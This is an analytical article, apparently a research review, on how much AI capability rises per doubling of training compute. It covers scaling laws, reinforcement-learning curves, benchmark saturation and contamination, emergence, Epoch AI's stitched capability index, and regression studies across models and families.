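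The exponents also depend on the data. *Scaling an Autoregressive Transformer for Single-Cell Generation* (2026) reports α = 0.81 and β = 0.57 for a model of biological cells, fitted to 22 combinations of model size and data. With these exponents, reducible loss falls 21% per doubling of compute. This shows that the 10 to 12% figure is specific to certain text and training recipes, though it has no bearing on how well language models will do.

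### Do the exponents hold at larger scale?

Hoffmann and colleagues saw a slight curve where a power law predicts a straight line, so fits to their smallest models gave different forecasts from fits to their largest. Later tests give mixed results. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) describes a recipe that enlarges the model during training and improves the exponent. A law fitted to runs between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁰ FLOP slightly overestimated the loss of a 7.4-billion-parameter model trained with eight times the largest fitted compute. This supports the exponent over three more doublings of compute, but the training compute of Llama 3.1 405B is another 15 or 16 doublings higher.

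The longest successful extrapolation among the recent studies comes from particle physics. In *Predict before you train* (2026), a law fitted to runs of up to 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP predicted the loss of five later models to within 1%. The largest of these used 113 times that much compute, or nearly seven doublings, though the particle physics data may be more regular than text.

The choice of formula affects how far beyond the fitted runs a scaling law can predict accurately. *Skaling* (2026) compares the Chinchilla formula with one that lets parameters and tokens interact, as an earlier formula of Kaplan's did. When the researchers fitted the Chinchilla formula to a limited set of runs, its error was about four times as large far outside the fitted range as inside it, and six times as large as the modified formula's error there. With a fuller set of runs, the two formulas had nearly the same error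 far outside the range. A law's apparent failure can therefore be largely due to having too few runs.

*Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) reanalyzes the Chinchilla data and finds that, at the higher compute budgets, using a fitted trend to choose among the existing runs led to about 0.04 nats more loss than the best available choice. Doubling compute at 10²¹ FLOP lowers loss by only 0.057 nats, so a modest error in applying the scaling law can cancel most of the gain from a doubling. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a survey that found that published scaling laws are hard to reproduce and that those built from small models are unreliable.

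No public experiment appears to have tested the power law's exponent for language with a fixed training recipe at the compute of current frontier models. Extrapolating the power law is reasonable for a few doublings of compute past the data, but it is little more than a guess for 10 or 15 doublings.

### Reinforcement learning

Researchers usually judge reinforcement learning by pass rate, the share of attempts at a task that succeed. Because a pass rate can't exceed 100%, it needs a different curve. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) on training, mostly on maths problems, and fitted

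P = P₀ + (P_max − P₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^s)

P₀ is the pass rate before this training, and P_max is the ceiling. C here is reinforcement-learning compute alone, C_mid is the amount that brings half of the total gain, and s sets the steepness of the curve. For their best recipe, s was about 2. With s = 2, a model trained with half of C_mid has made 20% of its eventual gain, and successive doublings take it to 50%, 80%, 94% and 98%. A doubling can therefore add 30% of the total gain or only 4%, depending on where the model is on the curve.

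The curve forecast results well over short ranges of compute. Khatri and colleagues fitted it to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of training for an 8-billion-parameter model, and it closely predicted the results up to 100,000, one doubling later. For a larger mixture-of-experts model, Llama 4 Scout, its predictions held from 16,000 to 45,000 GPU-hours, or about 1.5 doublings.

The ceiling depends on the recipe and the model. Using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the fitted ceiling from 52% to 61% in one comparison, while repeated runs of the final recipe differed by only about 2 points. Some recipes that were ahead at small amounts of compute had lower ceilings. Scout, the larger model, overtook the smaller one with a sixth of the smaller model's reinforcement-learning compute. Extra compute in these experiments meant more passes over the same 53,000 or so problems, so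 a developer who kept adding new problems might not hit the same ceiling.

Training a model on one subject doesn't reliably improve it at others. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model and a Gemma model on the same 48,000 maths problems. Both improved at maths, but on many other tasks one model improved while the other got worse. The researchers also fitted curves to the early part of training, and these predicted later results better for some training problems and test subjects than for others.

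Reinforcement learning can distort measurements of the gain per doubling of total compute. Khatri and colleagues report that DeepSeek's R1-Zero used 3.75% as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training, and that OpenAI increased reinforcement-learning compute more than tenfold between o1 and o3. If a developer starting from R1-Zero's share raised reinforcement-learning compute tenfold and left pre-training unchanged, reinforcement-learning compute would double 3.3 times, but total compute would double only 0.4 times. Any resulting jump in capability would look very large per doubling of total compute.

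### Why loss is not a measure of capability

A fall of 0.05 nats has no fixed practical value, because it could come from slightly better guesses about common words or from much better answers to a few hard questions. Kaplan and colleagues warned that a smooth improvement in loss might hide what look like qualitative changes in capability.

Another difficulty is that, under the power law, each doubling of compute reduces the loss by fewer nats than the one before, while a score such as the ECI is supposed to rise by roughly the same amount each time. If it does, the corrected Chinchilla formula implies that a fall of 0.01 nats corresponds to about five times as many points at 10²⁵ FLOP as at 10²¹. An analyst could instead use the logarithm of the reducible loss, the part above the estimated floor, because it falls by equal steps. But the result would then depend on the estimate of the floor,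 and for large models even a small error in that estimate is large relative to the reducible loss.

Within a single experiment, loss can still track capability closely. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* reports that models with the same loss had about the same test performance, whether their developers had repeated or paraphrased the training text. The relation is weaker when training recipes differ. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) found that among models with only pre-training, those trained with more compute sometimes scored lower on benchmarks.

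Losses from different developers usually can't be compared, because loss is an average per token and tokenisers cut text into pieces of different lengths. Kaplan's tokens averaged 4.3 characters. A model with a loss of 2.0 nats on those tokens would have a loss of 1.4 nats on tokens averaging 3 characters if it predicted the text as a whole equally well. The apparent 30% improvement would come entirely from the shorter tokens.

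Dividing the total loss by the number of characters or bytes removes this effect, and Hoffmann and colleagues did so when they compared Chinchilla with Gopher. The models must still predict the same text, because some kinds of text are easier to predict than others, and that text should not be in any model's training data. Hoffmann and colleagues worried that the test passages were more likely to be in Chinchilla's training data, which contained four times as much text as Gopher's. They therefore gave more weight to tests such as MMLU, where they considered such leakage less of a concern.

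## Scoring capability on a fixed set of benchmarks

Loss doesn't show which tasks a model can do, so most comparisons of capability use benchmark scores. The simplest compute-based measure is the number of percentage points that each doubling of training compute adds to scores on a fixed benchmark suite (a set of tests on which many models have scores). This number depends heavily on how hard the tests are for the models being compared.

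### Why scores follow an S-curve

A test mixes easy and hard questions. A weak model fails nearly all of them, and it still fails most of them after a modest improvement. A strong model has only a few hard questions left to gain. Between these extremes, many questions are just within or just out of reach, so a small improvement changes many answers. Plotted against the logarithm of compute, the score therefore traces an S-curve, which analysts usually write as

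score = σ(a + b × log₂ C), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The first pair of brackets contains the log-odds, which is the natural logarithm of the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. A score of 50% has log-odds of 0, and a score of 90% has log-odds of 2.2. Each doubling of compute adds b to the log-odds.

Suppose b is 0.24, a plausible value for a fixed training recipe. Each doubling then multiplies the odds of a right answer by e^0.24, or 1.27, wherever the model starts. The gain in percentage points varies widely:

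| Score before | Score after one doubling | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2.5% | 0.5 |
| 10% | 12.4% | 2.4 |
| 50% | 56.0% | 6.0 |
| 90% | 92.0% | 2.0 |
| 99% | 99.2% | 0.2 |

For a score p, the gain per doubling is roughly b × p × (1 − p), which is largest at 50%. The same recipe could therefore produce a gain nearly 30 times larger on a test where the models score 50% than on one where they score 99%. At this rate, a model needs about nine doublings to go from 50% to 90%, and another ten to reach 99%.

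Zhang and colleagues checked the shape of the curve on thousands of open models and six benchmarks. For each benchmark, they estimated the score that only 2% of models exceed at a given amount of pre-training compute. They fitted several kinds of curve to models from one period and tested them on models from the next. The share of new models scoring below the S-curve differed from the intended 98% by an average of 2.2 percentage points. The error was 2.4 points for a more flexible curve and 3.6 for a flat line that ignored compute. The flat line's error was close enough to the S-curve's to suggest that the test was not very demanding.

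If a model can score points by guessing, analysts should rescale its score before calculating log-odds, so that guessing counts as 0% and a perfect score as 100%. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, offers four options per question, so random answers earn about 25%. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a score of 42% is attainable on GPQA at 10²⁴ FLOP, which rescales to only 23%.

### Floors and ceilings

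Log-odds solve the problem of unequal percentage points in principle, but they work badly near the ends of the scale, and at 100% they are infinite. On a 100-question test, a model that goes from 50 right answers to 51 gains 0.04 in log-odds, equivalent to a sixth of a doubling at the rate above. A model that goes from 98 to 99 gains 0.70, equivalent to almost three doublings, though the whole difference could come from one lucky guess.

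Epoch AI finds that benchmarks also tend to saturate within one to three years, which means scores get too close to the maximum to separate good models from better ones. Zhang and colleagues estimated how the attainable score of a 13-billion-parameter model changed from 2022 to 2026. It rose from 3% to 94% on MATH Lvl 5, a set of difficult competition problems, but only from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to the MMLU exam. A developer who then doubled the compute of the best 13-billion-parameter model could gain at most 6 points on MATH Lvl 5, while MMLU-Pro still had room for 48.

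Replacing an easy test with a hard one can leave weaker models scoring near zero, so no single test works well across a wide range of training compute. In Epoch AI's data, OpenAI's GPT-5 mini scores 78% on a mock version of the AIME, an American school mathematics competition, and 19% on FrontierMath, a set of much harder problems. Most models from a few years earlier would score close to zero on FrontierMath, so their scores wouldn't show how much they differed from one another.

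### Faulty questions and contamination

Errors in a benchmark can lower the highest score a model can realistically reach. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 problems from real software projects. A model writes a fix for each problem, and hidden tests check whether the fix works. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. At least 59.4% of the audited problems (about 82, or 16% of the whole benchmark) had test cases that reject correct solutions. OpenAI said the benchmark had lost its value as a measure of coding ability, and Epoch AI's own review rated it "Flawed" in September 2026.

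If those 82 problems were impossible to pass honestly, the ceiling would be about 84%. For two models that score 75% and 80%, an analyst who assumes a ceiling of 100% gets a difference of 0.29 in log-odds, or 1.2 doublings at 0.24 each. With a ceiling of 84%, the difference is 0.94, or almost four doublings. The audit concentrated on problems that were hard for models, so the error rate among the remaining 362 is probably lower.

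OpenAI's audit also found that frontier models had seen some of the problems during training. This contamination can raise a score without any improvement in ability. On SWE-bench Verified, it counteracts the effect of the faulty tests, because a model that remembers the accepted fix can pass a test that rejects other correct fixes. The score alone doesn't show which of the two errors is larger.

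Zhang and colleagues looked for contamination in the 2025 AIME by comparing each model's score with its score on MATH-500, an older test. If developers had trained on the 2025 questions, models released after the February competition should have done better on it than their MATH-500 scores would predict. Among 90 models with overlapping scores, the newer ones did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.15). This result doesn't rule out a modest effect, and the method can't detect contamination that raises both scores together.

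Keeping the questions secret helps. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, has raised the share of secret questions in recent versions of its index from 20% to 45%, according to *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı*, an article from TRT Haber, the Turkish state broadcaster's news service. However, outsiders can't check secret questions for errors, which is a drawback for long comparisons.

### Changes in the test conditions and the mix of subjects

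A model's score also depends on inference compute, the computing power it uses while answering. On one version of its index, Artificial Analysis gives GPT-6 Astra 57 points at the maximum reasoning setting and 43 at the lowest. If the index behaved like a single test, the gap would be 0.56 in log-odds, equal to the gain from 2.3 doublings of training compute at 0.24 each. OpenAI trained the model only once, so training can't explain the gap. An analyst who compared one developer's model at its highest setting with another's at its lowest could therefore mistake a difference in settings for an effect of training.

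The software around the model can affect scores even more. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a model can work out the rules of unfamiliar environments. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* quotes ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, as reporting that Astra scored 63%, and 99% when a new adapter connected it to the test. The higher score measures the model and the adapter together. Prompts and tools cause the same problem, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* notes that the results Epoch AI collects from outside sources generally don't come from the same setup for every model.

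One solution is to use the same setup and reasoning setting for every model, but most models from before late 2024 have no reasoning setting. An analyst can instead report the cost of each score. On one version of the Artificial Analysis index, Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 both scored 53, but TRT Haber reports that Astra cost $3.26 per task and Fable 5.1 cost $7.63.

That tie came from a change in the mix of tests. When OpenAI released Astra, Fable 5.1 led it by 66 points to 61. Four days later, Artificial Analysis added new tests and removed GPQA Diamond, which models had saturated, and Fable 5.1's lead narrowed to 57 to 55. Three days after that, the company added two more tests, one of work in a computer terminal and one of workflow automation, and the models tied at 53. Fable 5.1's score had fallen 13 points in a week, although the model had not changed. Updating a suite to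 keep it current means that scores from different versions are no longer on the same scale.

Every suite has some weighting of subjects, even if its designers never chose one. A suite that averages ten maths tests and two coding tests mostly measures maths. A developer that used extra compute to improve its model's coding would then seem to have gained little.

### Training aimed at the test

A developer can raise a model's score without access to the test questions by training it on similar material, such as multiple-choice questions or school maths problems. This complicates comparisons between older and newer models, though it is neither cheating nor contamination. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, measured the effect of such training on scores for MMLU and for GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems.

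One study collected more than 50 open models that had only been pre-trained, and used a regression to compare those from before and after November 2023 at equal training compute. The newer models were ahead by about 7 percentage points on MMLU and by more than twice that on GSM8K. At face value, this looks like algorithmic progress.

The researchers then gave every model the same extra training on data relevant to the test and scored them again. The older models improved a great deal and the newer ones much less. At equal compute, the newer models' advantage essentially disappeared on both tests.

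Results on two other tests support the same explanation. On ARC, a science exam, and HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, the newer models had no clear advantage when the researchers compared the probabilities a model assigned to each possible answer text. An advantage appeared when the researchers rewrote the same questions in MMLU's format, with lettered options. Much of what the newer models had learned was therefore how to handle questions in that format.

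The result means that a gain per doubling along the frontier, measured on a fixed suite, can include test preparation. If developers prepare more with each generation, the gain looks larger than it would on tasks that nobody prepared for. The newer recipes can still be valuable, because a model that can already do a task is more useful than one that needs further training. The study covers two main benchmarks and models from before reasoning systems became common.

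The results of Zhang and colleagues fit this account on some subjects. They measured the best scores after post-training, when most models have had some training on the format. On four of their six benchmarks, the attainable score at a given amount of compute barely changed between mid-2024 and early 2025. On MATH Lvl 5 it kept rising, mainly among models trained with the most compute. Better maths training probably explains much of that rise, though scores on the benchmark don't distinguish general mathematical skill from training on competition problems.

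### Do abilities appear suddenly?

A fixed suite can also make an ability seem to appear all at once. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extending the trend from the smaller ones. On MMLU, models trained with about 10²² FLOP did no better than guessing, while models trained with 3 to 5 × 10²³ FLOP, five or six doublings more, did much better.

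An ordinary S-curve with a gain of 0.24 per doubling is too gentle to produce such a jump. Five doublings would lift a score from 5% to only 15%. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) offered an explanation in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, which is that the jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose an answer consists of ten tokens, and the model earns credit only if all ten are right. If it gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, its score is p¹⁰. With the same gain of 0.24 per doubling applied to single tokens, the results are as follows:

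| Doublings of compute | Chance of getting one token right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55% | 0.2% |
| 5 | 80% | 11% |
| 10 | 93% | 48% |
| 15 | 98% | 80% |

The middle column rises gradually, while the last one stays near zero and then climbs. On a 100-question test, a model with a true score of 0.2% would usually get none right, and a researcher would conclude that it lacked the ability.

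Schaeffer and colleagues found this pattern in GPT-3's arithmetic. The jumps largely disappeared when they counted how many digits were wrong, or used enough questions to detect very low scores. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gives partial credit. Schaeffer and colleagues also produced artificial jumps in image models by choosing a strict enough rule.

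Wei replied in a blog post that strict scoring rules are often the right ones, because a sum with one wrong digit is still wrong. Gentler scoring also may not always remove the jump. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) plotted scores against pre-training loss. On several tasks, performance stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell below a certain value and then improved, even with measures that give partial credit.

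In 2024, Schaeffer and a different group of colleagues studied a further complication with multiple-choice tests. A model's answer counts as right if it gives the correct option a higher probability than each wrong one. The probability of the correct option may rise smoothly with compute, but the score also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options, which are harder to predict. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that as they gave models more training on the test task, scores rose above guessing at smaller amounts of compute, and the jump gradually turned into a smooth rise.

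Strict scoring, small tests and unfamiliar formats explain many of the reported jumps, so a jump in a benchmark score is poor evidence of a sudden change inside the model. Forecasting is still difficult, because scores at the floor give almost no information about when they will start to rise. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* reports the same problem with the newest and hardest tests. Nearly all models score near the floor on them, so estimates of their difficulty have wide margins of error and are probably too high.

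### Stitching benchmarks together

If no single test covers the whole range of models, analysts can join several tests that overlap. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which Epoch AI wrote with two researchers from Google DeepMind and published in December 2025, does so with one equation:

score = σ(α × (C − D))

In this equation, C is the model's capability (not its compute), and D and α are the benchmark's difficulty and slope. The expected score is 50% when capability equals difficulty. The slope is higher for a benchmark whose questions are all about equally hard, because a small improvement in capability then changes many answers. The method adapts item response theory, which exam boards use to compare students who took different exams.

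Suppose model X scores 40% on an easy test and model Y scores 80%. If the slope is 1, Y is 1.8 units ahead of X, the difference between the log-odds of their scores. On a harder test with the same slope, Y scores 20% and Z scores 60%, so Z is 1.8 units ahead of Y. Z is therefore 3.6 units ahead of X, although X and Z never took the same test. The real calculation estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, by minimising the squared differences between the predicted and actual scores.

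Ho and his co-authors had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks. These cover about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs, because few models have scores on more than a handful of benchmarks. They left out models with scores on three benchmarks or fewer, since so few scores would link a model only weakly to the rest.

Benchmark scores alone don't determine the scale. Adding the same number to every capability and every difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, and so does halving all the slopes while doubling all the capabilities and difficulties. The researchers therefore set the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, to 0 and its slope to 1. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet 1.81, and GPT-5 2.65.

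The ECI uses the same equation but fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The current version, described in Epoch AI's *Methodology*, estimates a range of plausible values for each model instead of a single best fit, except for these two, whose values are fixed. To be included, a model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% after an adjustment for guessing and similar effects. This requirement excludes models that have results only at the floor or the ceiling.

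Epoch AI shows how the slope matters by comparing two benchmarks of the same difficulty. WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning tasks, has a slope of 0.08 on the ECI scale, and ARC-AGI, a test of abstract puzzles, has a slope of 0.21. A model needs about 35 more ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only 13 on ARC-AGI. A gain of 2.4 ECI points, the average per doubling in the Llama 3.1 family, would raise a score of 50% by about 5 percentage points on WeirdML and 12 on ARC-AGI. On a test with a slope of 0.1, the same gain would add the 0.24 in log-odds used in the examples above.

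The method calculates ECI from test scores alone, without using release dates or training compute. This is its most useful feature for a compute-based measure, because a relation between ECI and compute can't simply be an assumption built into the calculation. ECI also predicts individual results fairly well. On average, it accounts for 81% of the variation in benchmarks with more than 40 scores and 71% in those with more than 25.

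### Limits of the stitched scale

The method assumes that one number can describe a model's ability at everything. Its prediction errors show where this assumption fails. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which requires interpreting images. Google's Gemini models tended to do the opposite. Zhang and colleagues looked for separate abilities in their six benchmarks and found three that together explained about 95% of the variation. Only the first clearly rose with pre-training compute. An index that concentrates on this shared ability may therefore track compute well, but it will miss skills that depend more on the choice of data and post-training.

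The units are also arbitrary. A model with an ECI of 150 is not 15% more capable than one with 130, because the zero point has no meaning. Differences are easier to interpret. Epoch AI's *FAQ* says that a 10-point jump should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale, but this depends on the shape of the S-curve. A curve with longer or shorter tails could fit the test results about as well and would change the distances between models, mostly for those near the top or bottom of the range the tests cover. The ranking would hardly change, but the capability gain per doubling of training compute depends on those distances.

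Splitting a benchmark also changes the result. The method treats the average score on each benchmark as one observation, whether the benchmark has a few dozen questions or roughly 16,000, as MMLU does. If someone split MMLU in half and entered the halves separately, it would count about twice as much, even though the models had answered the same questions. Using scores for individual questions would solve this, but many developers and test providers publish only averages.

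A model's score can also change after its release. Epoch AI recalculates all model scores and benchmark difficulties together whenever it adds data, so new results can change a benchmark's estimated difficulty and, with it, the scores of all the models that took it. Epoch AI's *Overview* reports that the index had grown from its original 38 benchmarks to 41 by June 2026. The changes can be small. Grok 4's score of 2.51 on the original scale converts to 146.7 ECI points, and a later edition gives it 146.9. But if a doubling is equivalent to two or three points, even a one-point revision matters, so an analyst should take all the scores from the same edition.

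Stitching benchmarks into an index carries over their errors, whether from faulty questions or from developers training for the test. Epoch AI says there is some evidence that developers of open-weight models optimise for benchmarks more aggressively than others. This is a problem for a measure based on compute, because most recent models with reliable compute figures are open-weight. If developers do this equally at every level of compute, all the scores rise and the slope doesn't change, but if developers of larger or newer models do it more, the estimated gain per doubling of compute will be too high.

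### How the choice of subjects changes the ranking

Epoch AI also calculates separate scores for mathematics and software engineering. The method, described in *Domain-specific ECI*, keeps each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general index and estimates the models' capabilities again from the tests in one subject. A model with a maths score of 160 does as well on maths tests as expected for a model with a general ECI of 160.

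In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the highest general score at 166, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. Astra also had a record maths score of 170, but Fable 5.1 led on software engineering by 167 to 164, so the ranking depended on which benchmarks were used. Astra's two-point general lead is weak evidence that it is the better model overall, because the intervals around recent frontier models' general scores are five or six points wide in Epoch AI's table from that month.

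Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that Claude models from most generations score higher on software, and lower on maths, than their general Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) score would suggest. The gap in maths had nearly closed for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7. A comparison of gains per doubling of training compute between Anthropic and another developer would therefore depend on how many coding tests the suite contained.

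Epoch AI scales the subject scores to rise at the same overall pace as the general index. This removes any long-run difference between subjects, so the scores can't show whether compute improves maths faster than software. They can still show a sudden jump in one subject, or a developer whose models move from below average to above average in it.

Assessments of models can differ even within a single subject. OpenAI calls Astra the best model for software engineering to date, but Epoch AI's software score conflicts with that claim. On a separate index of coding agents, Astra and Fable 5.1 tie at 62, each running in its own developer's coding software (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Astra leads OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, by seven points on that index. It also leads Sol by 56% to 37% on Terminal-Bench, which tests work in a computer terminal, but trails it by 68% to 72% on DeepSWE,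 another coding test.

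## Measured capability gains per doubling

Most studies report the gain from a tenfold increase in training compute. If each tenfold increase adds a fixed amount, dividing that amount by 3.32 gives the gain per doubling. If a study reports a slope per natural-log unit of compute, multiplying the slope by 0.693 gives the gain per doubling. Researchers have estimated these gains for test scores, the length of tasks, professional work and political persuasion.

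### Test scores across 809 models

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, have the largest sample. It covers 809 models from October 2022 to March 2025, with their scores on MMLU-Pro and their compute from the formula 6ND. Most are open-weight models from a public leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The researchers left out reasoning models because they had no data on the compute those models use while answering. They rescaled the scores to allow for guessing and fitted

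log-odds of score = constant + β × log₁₀ C + period effect + developer effect + remainder

The models are grouped into three periods of nine to twelve months. All models from the same period share a period effect, which captures improvements that spread through the whole field. The developer effect captures a company's lasting advantage, the "secret sauce" of the title. The remainder is specific to each model. β measures how scores differ with training compute among models from the same developer and period.

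The estimate of β is 0.79 per tenfold increase, or 0.24 per doubling, with a 95% interval of 0.12 to 0.35. Across that interval, a doubling would raise a 50% score to between 53% and 59%. The estimate only approximates the gain at a fixed recipe, because a developer can use different data or methods for two models in the same period.

The slope is much lower for large models. The researchers split 122 models from ten major developers at the median compute. A doubling added 0.33 to the log-odds in the smaller half and 0.14 in the larger half. Returns may diminish with scale, but errors in the compute figures could produce the same pattern. Many of the largest models are closed, and overestimating their compute would flatten the slope. Between the first and last time periods, the slope rose from 0.19 to 0.24 per doubling, but the uncertainty was larger than the change.

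Dividing a period or developer effect by β converts it into an equivalent amount of compute. By this calculation, shared progress made training 7.5 times as efficient between the first period and the last, equivalent to 2.9 doublings of compute. All of that gain came between the first period and the second, which began in October 2023. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that models from after November 2023 were better prepared for MMLU-style questions, so test preparation could account for part of the gain. The estimate also depends heavily on the sample, since the same calculation gives 2.2-fold for the major developers and 51-fold for the larger half of their models.

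Differences between developers are larger. Mertens and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek used compute 2.3 times as efficiently as small developers, and Microsoft about 60 times as efficiently. They count teacher models as part of a developer's technology, so some of this advantage may come from compute that the formula leaves out.

Compute efficiency also varies widely among models from the same developer. After adjusting for release period, a model at the 10th percentile of efficiency needed 41 times as much compute as one at the 90th percentile to reach the same score. That is 5.4 doublings, enough to separate a score of 50% from one of 78%. On MATH Level 5, the ratio was 186. Some of the models are specialised for particular subjects, and errors in the compute figures probably widen the spread further. A single pair of models from one company is therefore a poor guide to how much a doubling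 of compute raises scores.

### Why compute explains more at the frontier

Across all 809 models, compute explains 32% of the variation in scores. Developer effects explain 14% and period effects about 7%, which leaves 47% unexplained. Compute's share is modest partly because the leaderboard contains many versions of the same base models. The researchers found training-data sizes for 211 base models, which appear in 770 leaderboard entries after various kinds of further training. Versions of one base model usually have the same compute figure, so compute can't explain why their scores differ. Among the major developers, which have fewer such versions, compute's share rises to 45%.

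Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90% of performance at the frontier to compute. They took the highest-scoring models of the first and last periods, Meta's Llama 2 70B and OpenAI's GPT-4.5, and added up the regression terms behind each score. Compute made up 77% of the total for Llama 2 70B and 88% for GPT-4.5. These shares depend on the level from which compute is counted. The published values are consistent with a starting point of about 10¹⁸ FLOP, while a starting point of 10²² FLOP would give 52% and 81%.

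The change from one model to the other doesn't depend on a starting point:

| Contribution | Change in log-odds, Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 |
|---|---|
| Training compute | +2.9 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 |
| Developer | +0.3 |
| Peculiar to the model | −1.3 |
| Total (30.2% to 84.6%) | +2.5 |

The parts don't add up exactly because of rounding. Compute accounts for more than the whole increase because GPT-4.5 scored lower than the regression predicts for a model of its size. In the researchers' data, the two models differ in compute by a factor of almost 5,000, or about 12 doublings, and no difference in recipe is nearly that large. Two typical models on the leaderboard often have similar compute, so the recipe matters more when comparing them.

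The compute figure for GPT-4.5 is doubtful, however. The researchers used 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, based on estimates from the website LifeArchitect.ai, while Epoch AI's evidence about the hardware implies between 1.2 × 10²⁶ and 5.6 × 10²⁶. At 2 × 10²⁶, the models would be 8 doublings apart, and compute would contribute 1.9 of the 2.5. With the original compute figure but the lower slope for large models, it would contribute 1.7.

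When Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without the LifeArchitect.ai estimates, DeepSeek V3 became the top model of the last period. They put its compute at about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP and the contribution of compute at 1.5 in log-odds. Their FLOP figure matches the model's total of 671 billion parameters, but DeepSeek V3 is a mixture-of-experts model in which only 37 billion are active for each token. With active parameters and DeepSeek's 14.8 trillion training tokens, the formula gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and compute would contribute only 0.5 of a 1.8 rise in log-odds. The parts of the published breakdown for this comparison also add up to 1.2, while the stated total is 2.5.

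Compute therefore still contributed the most to the rise from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5, though probably less than the headline suggests. For the rise to DeepSeek V3, the recipe seems to have mattered more than compute.

### Model families on a common scale

Comparing models within one family comes closer to holding the recipe fixed. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* does this with the stitched capability scale, fitting a straight line to each family:

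capability = k × ln C + b

A better recipe raises b, and k measures the return to compute. The researchers had enough data for three of Meta's model families, with four models in each. In the ECI column below, 0.84 units on the original scale equal 20 points, the distance between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

| Family | k | Capability units per doubling | ECI points per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
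| LLaMA | 0.18 | 0.12 | 3.0 |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 3.3 |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 2.0 |
| Average | 0.168 | 0.12 | 2.8 |

The LLaMA 3.1 result is close to the 2.4 points calculated earlier from a newer edition of the ECI. Each family has four models, so one unusual score can noticeably shift the slope.

The researchers were more suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 slope than of the other two. They couldn't explain why it was so low, and knew of no distillation in the smaller models. One possible explanation is that Meta used the 405B model to improve the smaller ones. Another is diminishing returns, since the LLaMA 3.1 models used more compute than their predecessors.

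Including distilled models let the researchers add a fourth family, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Its k of 0.15 corresponds to 2.5 ECI points per doubling, within the range of the Meta families.

A line fitted to every model with a compute estimate is steeper, with a k of 0.22, or 3.6 ECI points per doubling. The 95% interval for this k is 0.19 to 0.24, much narrower than four models could give. But the researchers warn that the estimate is biased upwards because newer models tend to have both more compute and better recipes. When they added release dates to the regression, the implied k fell to roughly 0.12.

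### The length of tasks

Whitfill and colleagues measured the return to compute in a unit that is easier to picture, the time horizon. They used the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families and fitted

ln H = constant + γ × ln C

where H is the time horizon. Each combination of family and test has its own constant, but all of them share one slope, γ. The estimate of γ is 0.454, so a doubling of compute multiplies the horizon by 2^0.454, or 1.37. At a fixed recipe, a model that can do one-hour tasks half the time would reach 82 minutes after one doubling, and its horizon would double after 2.2 doublings.

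The shared slope explained 90.6% of the variation within the groups (R² = 0.906). A high value is unsurprising because larger models in a family nearly always do better. It is more informative that one slope fits two families with different recipes. The evidence is weaker than 30 independent data points would provide, because the same models appear on several tests. The researchers also inferred most of the horizons from benchmark scores. They ran the Llama models on METR's own tasks, but less carefully than METR normally does.

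The line levelled off for the largest models. Whitfill and colleagues suspected that the Llama family's shared training text was responsible. They used the Chinchilla formula to predict each model's loss, then calculated the least compute that could reach the same loss with a good balance of parameters and text. Plotting the horizon against this adjusted compute made the line straighter and raised the R² to 0.949.

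The slope of 0.454 comes from the adjusted data, so the 37% gain applies to a balanced doubling. The adjustment increases the gap between Llama 3.1 8B and 405B from 5.7 doublings to about 7 or 8, depending on which published constants are used. If the Llama 3.1 family followed the shared slope exactly, each doubling of its actual compute would have lengthened the horizon by roughly 46 to 56%.

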